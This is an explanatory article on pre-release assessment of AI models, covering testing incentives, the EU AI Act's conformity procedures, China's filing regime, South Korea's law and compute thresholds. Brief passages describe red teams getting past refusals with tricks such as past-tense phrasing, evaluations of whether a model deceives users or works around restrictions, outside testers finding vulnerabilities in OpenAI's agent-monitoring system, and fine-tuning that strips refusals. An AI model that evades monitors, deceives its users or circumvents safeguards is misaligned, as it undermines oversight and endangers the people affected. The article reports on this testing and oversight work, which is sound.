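# Penalties and pre-market assessment: how regulators get AI models evaluated before release

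## Why developers may release models that nobody else has tested

Pre-market assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is an examination of its capabilities, risks or safeguards before the developer releases it. Some laws require one, with fines or a sales ban for developers that skip it. Where no law does, developers test their own models and invite outsiders in if they choose to. This is unusual for such a widely used technology. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, that consumer products, company accounts and the food supply all face stricter outside scrutiny.

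### Models, tests and testers

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that gets its abilities from training rather than hand-written rules. The developer feeds it text, images or other data, and a training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well at a task such as predicting the next word. Further training then prepares it for use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

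Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the company. Customers usually access it over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can withdraw them. A company can also have its own staff use a model without releasing it, which is called internal deployment.

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them, which is easier to measure. Both approaches single out frontier models because they are new, so people understand their abilities and risks least.

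An evaluation is any activity that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. To check for dangerous capabilities, testers give the model tasks from, say, a cyberattack or making a biological weapon, score the results, and judge how much the model would help a malicious user. In 2025, after such tests, several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards, Bengio and colleagues report.

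Those safeguards also need testing. A "red team" plays the attacker and tries to get past the model's refusals and filters, sometimes with tricks as simple as putting a harmful request into the past tense. Other evaluations test behaviour, such as whether a model with tools and a goal deceives its user or works around a restriction it should respect. A red team with little time or access can miss a great deal, so a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence than it looks.

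The developer is the obvious tester because it has the model, the computers and the people who built it. Private assessors can also test models. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Governments have testing bodies too, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute.

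Some evidence suggests that outside testers find problems a developer would have missed. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by CAISI and the British institute turned up safety problems, which the developers then fixed before release. A fair number of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out assessments, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but METR's own record also supports it. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also points out that even full disclosure by a developer is limited to what the developer knows.

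All of this outside testing depends on the developer's permission. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice in which a company invites or pays evaluators and largely decides what they examine, how long they have and what they may publish. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with privileges like those of employees. Disputes over publishing the findings had begun by November.

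Testers can also lose permission. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that in that same September Anthropic declined, for the second time in a month, to submit a model to the British institute. The Trump administration had asked the developers not to share new models with Britain before release, so they were not acting only on their own preferences. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration dropped the request in October.

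### What favours an early release

A company weighs the consequences it will bear itself, but much of the harm from a bad model falls on other people. Economists call such harm a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates it with a recall of Volkswagen cars for a possible brake fault. A driver may pay more for a car with good brakes, but a pedestrian whom the car might hit has no part in the sale, so the price does not reflect the pedestrian's safety. AI models can likewise harm many people who have no part in selling or buying them. If someone uses a model to make fake intimate pictures of a stranger, the stranger suffers, and neither the user nor the developer pays for the harm.

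Competition also discourages testing, because testing takes time. According to Askell and colleagues, a company that arrives second may lose customers who have settled on a rival's product and find it a nuisance to switch, as well as scarce hardware, data and researchers. They add that being first is not always an advantage, because a follower can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in some industries followers have done better. Their argument therefore holds only for markets where speed brings at least a moderate advantage. They also suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race rather than one with a finishing line, with companies hurrying to stay a step ahead, especially when the gap between them is small. That seems the better description of an industry that replaces its leading models every few months, and it means that developers are tempted to cut testing short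 at every release.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 specialists' judgements, includes a comment that market forces will likely push firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. This is a single prediction, not a measurement. Brundage and colleagues describe a less stark case, in which companies pressure their safety teams to narrow the scope of a test, or to sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

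Outsiders are badly placed to object because the developer knows far more about the model. It knows what data went into training, which problems came up and how the internal tests went, and it can keep most of this to itself. It may have good reason to do so, since full publication would help competitors and attackers. Outsiders know least about models still inside the company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was growing dangerously fast. Customers and legislators have no ordinary way to check this claim.

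Outsiders' ignorance also hurts careful developers. If nobody outside a company can tell a thorough test from a superficial one, a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending far less. Developers may also not know enough about their own models, even if they know more than anyone else. People who have worked together on a model for a year may talk themselves out of their doubts, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues give for bringing in outsiders.

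### What holds a developer back

Askell and colleagues start from a standard result in the economics of product safety, which is that companies would spend the right amount on making a product safe if markets worked well and both companies and customers knew exactly how dangerous it was. Customers would avoid a dangerous product or pay less for it, a company that sold one would lose its reputation, and injured people would sue.

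Many people at these companies also care how their work affects the world. OpenAI halted the launch of a new model over safety concerns without waiting for a regulator, and Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects scientists' responses to that decision. Most leading developers now have a written safety policy, which typically names dangerous capabilities and the protections the company will add if a model turns out to have them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025.

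Each of these restraints has a weakness. Customers cannot see inside a model, so they mostly rely on the seller's account of it. Airline passengers cannot judge an aircraft's software either, but they can rely on a regulator who has examined it. A company's reputation suffers only when people learn of a failure and connect it with the company. Lawsuits also depend on making that connection. When an AI system does harm, the victim has to show whether the cause was the developer's design choice, the software that another company built around the model, or what the user asked for.

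A developer's own policy has a different weakness. The company can rewrite the policy, and it also judges whether a model has exceeded the policy's limits. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. There is little evidence on how well these policies work in practice.

An invented case shows how a sensible company can end up releasing too early. Alder, a developer, has a finished model and can release it today or after a month of outside testing. The month would cost Alder €42 million: €2 million for the testing and €40 million in profit on sales that would go to a rival. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a serious flaw, and an even chance that the testers would find the flaw and Alder would repair it. A flaw that slips through does €2 billion of damage, of which Alder would have to pay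 €400 million in compensation. For Alder, then, the testing is worth

0.05 × 0.5 × €400 million = €10 million,

which is far below its price. For everyone together it is worth

0.05 × 0.5 × €2 billion = €50 million,

which is more than the price. Alder releases today.

The gap is wider than that, because the rival earns much of the €40 million that the developer loses. But the result depends heavily on the quality of the test. If the testers would catch only one flaw in five, the month of testing is worth €20 million to everyone combined, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much users lose by waiting.

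### Control before release and sanctions afterwards

A regulator is a public body with legal power to make companies follow rules. It can act before or after a model is released. Ex ante control sets a condition that the developer must meet before release, such as an evaluation or an official's approval. Ex post control applies after release, through fines for breaking a rule or compensation for harm.

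Waiting until harm occurs lets a court see what went wrong instead of guessing, and it doesn't delay developers of safe models. Alder would have tested voluntarily if it had expected to pay the full €2 billion. But a company may not have enough money to pay for the worst harm its model could do, and it will pay nothing if nobody can trace the harm to the model. Some harm also can't be compensated. Control before release avoids these problems, but it delays safe models along with dangerous ones, and its effectiveness depends on the quality of the tests. Askell and colleagues note that economists and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a legal system should combine safety regulation with liability.

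A duty to submit a model for testing is an ex ante rule, but it needs an ex post penalty behind it. If the law told Alder to take the month for testing but set no penalty for refusing, Alder's figures would still be €42 million against €10 million. Alder might comply out of respect for the law or fear of bad publicity, but a less scrupulous rival might not, and would gain the sales that Alder gave up. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in voluntary audits. If only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the cost while the public stays exposed to risks from the rest.

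The penalty for skipping the assessment could be a fine, a ban on sales or the loss of government contracts, and it applies whether or not anyone comes to harm. This makes the regulator's task much easier than a victim's. The regulator has to show that the duty applied and that the model went on sale without the assessment, but it doesn't have to prove what caused a particular injury.

Such a penalty also helps a developer that is willing to wait. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would prefer to take more care if they could count on their competitors to do the same. Waiting put Alder at a disadvantage mainly because its rival did not wait. If both have to stop for a month, and each expects the other to obey, that disadvantage shrinks. Without a penalty for breaking the rule, neither can count on the other to obey it.

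### The position in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the European Union's executive, has been able to demand evaluations of general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In the United States, federal review is voluntary. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them. A separate White House accord, under which six companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First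 Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own laws on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals in Congress that would let the federal government block dangerous models, one of them by requiring approval before release, but none has become law.

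## Forms of assessment before release

Pre-market assessment can be compulsory or voluntary, but somebody has to examine the model, or at least evidence about it. Giving a regulator the company's name and address does not count. The examination also has to come before release, so a law must define exactly when release happens. The European Union's AI Act defines it as "placing on the market", the first time a company makes a system or model available on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the condition that the supply must also be part of a commercial activity, though it can be free of charge, so offering a free chatbot can count.

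### Five forms, from weakest to strongest

Forms of assessment differ in how much power outsiders have over the release. In the weakest form, the developer assesses its own model and publishes a report. Under a filing rule, it must also send information to an authority. An outside body may check or repeat the developer's work. Government testers may examine the model themselves without the power to block its release, as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute do. In the strongest form, an approval regime, the developer may not release the model until an authority agrees.

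Four questions help to tell these arrangements apart.

| Form | Who tests? | Against what standard? | Who decides on release? | What if the authority has not answered by the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own assessment with a published report | The developer | Usually its own safety policy | The developer | No answer is necessary |
| Filing with an authority | The developer, sometimes officials too | The law or the authority's guidance | The developer, unless the authority can refuse the filing | The developer waits only if it needs the authority's acceptance |
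| Check by an outside body | A private assessor | The law, a technical standard or a contract | The developer, unless the law makes a certificate compulsory | The developer waits only if it needs the certificate |
| Government testing without power to block | Officials | The officials' own tests | The developer | The developer can release |
| Approval | The developer, an assessor or officials | The law | The authority | The developer waits, unless the law treats silence as consent |

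The order is rough, because a private assessor whose certificate the developer legally needs has more power than a government laboratory that can only give advice. Power over the release also doesn't make a test better. An official who approves a model after reading the developer's paperwork may learn less than the two outsiders who spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. Laws also mix the forms, and the EU's procedure for high-risk systems contains most of them.

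### The EU procedure for high-risk systems

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's requirements. A system can be high-risk because of its use, and Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, policing and migration. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device.

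General-purpose models come under separate rules. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that only the Commission enforces those rules, which have their own fines and sales bans. Suppose Alder, the invented developer that released its model early, also sells a tool that uses the model to rank job applicants. The tool is high-risk because employers use it to choose staff. The model itself is not a high-risk system, and passing the tool's conformity assessment would not show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

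Nobody has to follow the procedure yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

*Article 16* lists the duties of the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The provider must build the system to meet the Act's requirements in areas such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. It must also have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing and testing the AI system and correcting faults. It must complete the conformity assessment before the AI system goes on sale.

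Alder has to assess its hiring tool itself. The European Commission's *Article 43*, part of the Commission's online edition of the Act, prescribes "internal control" for every use in Annex III except biometrics. *Annex VI* sets out what this involves:

1. Alder verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
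3. It verifies that the way it designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.

These are checks on procedures and documents. Alder should already have tested the tool, and no outsider has to repeat the tests. Nobody else has to agree to the result, so no authority has a deadline to meet.

Biometric systems may need an outside check. Suppose Alder also sells software that picks out faces in a stadium crowd. If Alder has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law, it may choose between internal control and an outside assessor called a notified body. It must use a notified body if it has applied only part of the standards, or if neither standards nor the Commission's substitute specifications exist. When standards are late, as they have been for the AI Act, more companies need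 an outside check, and the assessors have less agreed detail to work from.

A notified body is an organisation, often a commercial testing company, that a national authority has designated to assess products. It must be independent of the provider, although the provider normally chooses and pays it. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the assessor is instead a market surveillance authority, which usually checks products already on sale.

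The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes the assessment. Alder sends the notified body its technical documentation and details of its quality management system. Alder also declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another body, which makes it harder to seek out a lenient one. The notified body can have full access to the training and testing data, as far as its task requires, and can demand more evidence or further tests. If Alder's tests do not satisfy the notified body, that body must run adequate tests itself.

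The notified body can request access to the trained model, including its weights, only after it has exhausted every other reasonable way of checking the system, and it must give reasons for the request. If it finds Alder's own tests satisfactory, it can issue a certificate without running any itself. The outside check may therefore be a thorough technical examination or mostly a review of paperwork, depending on how easily the notified body is satisfied.

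The notified body either issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons. If the training data was the problem, Alder has to retrain the system before applying again. Annex VII sets no deadline for the decision and contains no rule that silence counts as consent. Alder can't sell the system until the assessment is complete, so a slow notified body delays the sale. In practice this is close to an approval regime, though the approver may be a private company.

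Amendments adopted in 2026 put the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, in charge of some of these assessments (Council of the EU, 2026). The office is responsible when the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions for some sensitive sectors. This would cover Alder's stadium software. But a notified body would still do the testing, because the Commission has to delegate it, and Alder would pay that body directly.

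Whichever route it took, Alder then draws up an EU declaration of conformity. The European Commission's *Article 47* requires the company to keep the declaration for ten years and give national authorities a copy on request. By making the declaration, Alder takes responsibility for compliance, even if a notified body has agreed that the system meets the requirements.

The next step is the CE marking, which also appears on products such as toys and kettles. The European Commission's *Article 48* requires the mark to be followed by the identification number of any notified body responsible for the assessment, so an informed buyer can tell whether a system was self-assessed or checked by an outside body.

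Alder must also register itself and the system in an EU database before sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, while systems for critical infrastructure go on national registers instead.

A provider may also conclude that its system, though in a listed area, is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. The system then needs no conformity assessment. The provider must register the system and document its reasoning, which an authority can ask to see, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. A company that wants to avoid conformity assessment may find this option more useful than a lenient assessor.

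A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. A system that continues to learn after sale does not need one for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. Once the duties apply, a company that skips the assessment procedure will risk the same maximum fine as for general-purpose models. For systems under the AI Office, the Council's text adds periodic payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company defies certain orders.

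The Commission could extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III. It would first have to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. Setting up the authorities has been slow. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act covered only eight of the 27 member states, seven months after the deadline for naming them.

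### China's filing regime

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. This normally includes chatbots open to the general public. The Measures don't apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

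In China, a generative AI service has to make an algorithm filing with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and a separate generative AI filing with the regulator's provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, describe both filings in their contribution on Chinese trends to the guide *Cybersecurity 2026*. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from the German China research institute MERICS, dates the older algorithm filing to rules of December 2021, which reflected concern about how algorithms spread content and make decisions.

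The two filings differ in timing. As written, the 2021 rules allow a provider to file its algorithm up to ten working days after the service starts. The generative AI filing, which depends on a security assessment, has to be completed before launch. A company that builds an application on someone else's filed model only has to register the application with the regulator's local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

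For the security assessment, providers use a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but the regulator relies on it for filings. The standard was developed from a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. Under that document, the provider prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and violations of other people's rights. The provider puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

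Two further tests measure refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer. Without the second test, a model that refused everything would pass.

These pass marks are far more concrete than anything in the EU's AI Act, and a company can check in advance whether its model meets them. But a model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The tests also mainly cover the content a model produces, not its dangerous capabilities.

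The provider runs the tests itself or hires an assessor. Officials then test the service with their own questions, and a provider whose model does badly has to adjust it and try again. The authority can withhold the filing number, so the procedure works much like approval, although the Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, suggests that the authority only puts the service on record. The 2021 rules give officials 30 working days to deal with a complete algorithm filing, but a filing is not automatically accepted if they don't respond.

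The number of successful filings has grown quickly. Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) reports 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 by the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, with another 955 applications on the local registers, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total therefore grew by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

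The regime has not kept the market small. But the figures leave out companies that failed or gave up, so they can't show how strict the assessment is or how many models changed because of it.

A live service must display its model's name and filing or registration number, which makes unfiled services easier to spot. Under Article 21 of the Measures, the authorities first apply the penalties for violations in other laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal data. If those laws have no suitable penalty, the authorities can warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the violation. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

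The April 2023 draft of the Measures also included a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the final version dropped it. The 2021 algorithm rules still contain a fine of that size. For a large company, losing the service matters much more than such a small fine. Article 20 of the Measures also lets the regulator arrange to block foreign services that break the rules.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

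South Korea's AI Basic Act, as it stood when it took effect on 22 January 2026, left far more to the developer. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations that also meet further conditions in a government decree. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

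This combines the developer's own assessment with a filing. Some assessment should happen before release, since that period is part of the system's life. But no official has to test the model, and the company can launch without waiting for the ministry to reply or agree.

The Act has separate rules for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy and hiring. A company must try to obtain outside inspection or certification before offering such a system, but it can still go ahead if it tries and fails to get a certificate.

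The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. If a company fails to assess a large model, the ministry must first investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine the company only if it disobeys. Some other failures, such as not telling users that a service relies on generative AI, lead to a fine more directly.

The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would impose no fines and investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. In December 2026, a developer that ignored its safety duties would therefore have little reason to expect a penalty. Even after the grace period, the fine would be tiny compared with the €42 million that a month of outside testing would have cost Alder.

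### A safety report that nobody checks

A developer that tests a model before release and publishes a safety report on launch day has carried out a pre-market assessment, even if nobody outside the company verifies any of it. The same tests run after launch would not count. If a safety report omits the test dates, it may be impossible to tell whether the developer ran the tests before or after release.

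Under internal control, Alder also tests its own hiring tool and decides for itself whether to sell it. But the law sets the requirements, and Alder must formally declare that the tool meets them. This makes a later penalty much easier to impose, because an authority can compare the tool with the legal requirements. A company that has only its own safety policy to follow can answer that the policy allowed the release.

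A published report may still be useful. Researchers can compare it with the model's behavior after release, and a law against false statements would give Alder a reason to be accurate even if nobody checked the report beforehand. But Alder could obey that law by accurately reporting a superficial test, so the law would not encourage more thorough testing.

### A review that runs out of time

Now suppose the law requires Alder to submit its model to an authority and wait 30 days before releasing it. The authority can forbid the release, but if it hasn't objected by the deadline, Alder may go ahead. This is weaker than an approval regime because Alder can release the model without explicit permission.

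How much the review achieves depends on whether the authority can finish in time. If it has enough staff to review four models a month and receives twelve, eight will go on sale after a month's delay and perhaps a partial test, but without a complete review. If the law treated the authority's silence as a refusal, those eight would wait instead, including any that were safe. The rule on silence therefore determines whether the public or the developers bear most of the burden of a shortage of examiners.

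From 1938, a company could sell a new drug in the United States 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected or extended the period. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The examiner, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time and kept the drug off the American market. If she had let the period expire without acting, the company could have started selling it. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug could not be sold until the agency approved it.

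## Which models and which releases the duty covers

The law has to define which models need an assessment and what counts as a release, because a threatened fine has little effect on a developer that doubts the rule applies. A developer that dislikes the duty can look for a way around either definition.

### Which models

Most laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, and so needs evaluation, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is 10²⁶ in the California, New York and Illinois laws and in the Great American AI Act, a 2026 draft federal bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

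Compute is a practical measure because developers have to book hardware before a large training run, so they can estimate the compute before the model exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore expect a developer to estimate the total training compute before the main run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission.

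For many language models the guidelines offer a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six arises because, for every token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model of 2024 with downloadable weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. With 405 billion weights, that gives

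6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

This is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half the American one, so the same model is presumed to be a systemic-risk model in the EU but is not a frontier model in California.

Deciding which compute to count is harder than calculating the total. Under the guidelines, a developer must include the compute it used to generate private training data, even for examples it discarded. It can leave out compute used for safety evaluations and failed experiments. The guidelines also accept an error of 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10²⁴ for a model whose actual compute is just over the threshold.

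Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more that it thinks are probably below that threshold but can't rule out. Its list stops around the middle of 2025, so the number in December 2026 must be considerably higher. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028.

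The higher American threshold only delays the point at which many models are covered. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. The first in its data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

The Commission can change the EU threshold. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to a change.

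In the meantime, the Act partly corrects for this because exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption. The legal category covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that its model is too far behind to qualify. The developer has to prove this, can't rely on safeguards it has added, and must keep meeting its duties while the Commission considers the argument. As the threshold becomes outdated, more developers will have reason to make this argument, and officials will spend more of their time on models that nobody is worried about.

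The duty could depend on measured capability from the start, which is closer to what people fear and would cover dangerous models that were cheap to train. But a developer would then have to test each model to find out whether the law required testing. A workable compromise might be a short, cheap screening test for every model and a full assessment for those that score highly, though a weak screening test would miss the models that matter most.

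An authority can also pick out models individually. The Commission may designate a model below 10²⁵ as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The extra duties then start when it informs the developer. This is useful for a surprisingly capable small model, but officials will often discover such a model only once it is on sale, too late for an assessment before release. (In the United States, the voluntary federal testing scheme has a classified threshold.)

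American legislators also use company revenue to decide which developers the duties cover. The state laws reserve some duties for "large" frontier developers, which in California means those with annual revenue above $500 million. The draft federal bill would exempt companies with revenue of $50 million or less entirely. Revenue is easy to check and gives some idea of who can afford an assessment, but it is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a very capable model.

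### Staying just below the line

To train a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B without taking on the EU's extra duties, Alder would have to stop after about 4.1 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, and the model would be weaker. That might be acceptable to a company that sells cheap models, but a company at the frontier couldn't compete. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, 46 times the EU threshold.

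There is no good evidence yet that developers deliberately keep training compute below the threshold. Epoch AI lists models just under 10²⁵ FLOP, including Meta's video generator Movie Gen and the language model Yi-Lightning, but some models would fall just below any threshold. Stronger evidence would be many models just below the threshold and few or none just above it.

The available estimates are too rough to show such a pattern. Where developers disclose little, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores. When it checked this method, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below it. A regulator who suspected a company of under-reporting would therefore need the company's own records.

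Developers may be able to avoid the duty more easily through the counting rules than by doing a smaller training run. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, and the developer need not count the compute that trained the large one. This exclusion is less certain if the same company made both, because the Commission treats a company's later work on a model as part of the same model. Some models also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute.

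### When a model counts as released

In the EU, placing a model on the market triggers the duty. California's SB 53 uses "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. The state laws and the draft federal bill require the developer's report before or at deployment.

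A developer may first release a model to a few chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Under the EU guidelines, a model is on the market when its developer first copies it onto a customer's own computers or offers it through a programming interface. The guidelines set no minimum number of customers, so a single European bank would probably be enough. Under SB 53, a bank using the model to look for flaws in its own software would also count as a third party using it and so trigger the duty, but an outside laboratory testing the model would not.

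The law requires the same assessment for a small release to trusted partners as for a launch to millions. This stops developers from putting off the assessment by calling a launch a preview, but it also places the full burden on small releases, which are a fairly careful way to learn how a model behaves.

Publishing the weights is a simpler case, because uploading them to a public site for download counts as market entry in the EU. The AI Act excuses some openly licensed models from paperwork such as technical documentation, but not if they carry systemic risk. SB 53's wording also fits downloadable weights, since it mentions copying and modification. The timing of the assessment matters most here because nobody can withdraw published weights.

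The European Commission and the American texts treat updates differently. Suppose Alder's assessed model goes on sale in March, and by September Alder has trained it much further. The Commission regards this as the same model, whose life began with the main training run, so the update is not a second market entry. The developer must still assess the risks throughout the model's life, more thoroughly before key decisions. The American texts treat a substantially modified model like a new one and require a new report. What counts as "substantial" is open to argument, though the draft federal bill would let the Commerce Secretary define it. California also adds the compute for later fine-tuning to the original total, so a model can cross the 10²⁶ threshold after its first release.

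A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the Commission considers the change significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the EU threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently that large. But a small amount of extra training can remove a model's refusals, which might change its risks far more than a large amount of training in Portuguese, for example. Because the one-third test is only indicative, the Commission could still act against a small but dangerous modification, though companies would struggle to predict when.

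The duties also don't apply to a developer that clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU from its model's distribution and use. If another company nevertheless builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. It must then evaluate a model that it did not train and may not fully understand. Without a clear exclusion, the original developer remains responsible.

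A developer that leaves the EU market loses its European customers, but its departure does little to protect Europeans if a criminal elsewhere uses the model to attack a European hospital. California is harder to leave, because SB 53's definition depends on whether a third party has access, not on where that party is. OpenAI and Anthropic also both have their headquarters in the state.

### Models that stay inside the company

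The AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it is on the market or in service. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues that this exclusion is much narrower than the complete exemption it may seem to give models that never leave the company, although he calls the question open. He works at Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models.

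An example illustrates his best argument. Alder builds a coding assistant on its new, unreleased model and gives it to its engineers in Dublin.

1. Under the Act, a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union". Alder has done that.
2. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Alder's model is therefore on the market.
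3. Article 2(8) covers only the work that came before this point, so it no longer protects Alder.

The same recital exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the recital's text, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also states that the exemption doesn't cover them.

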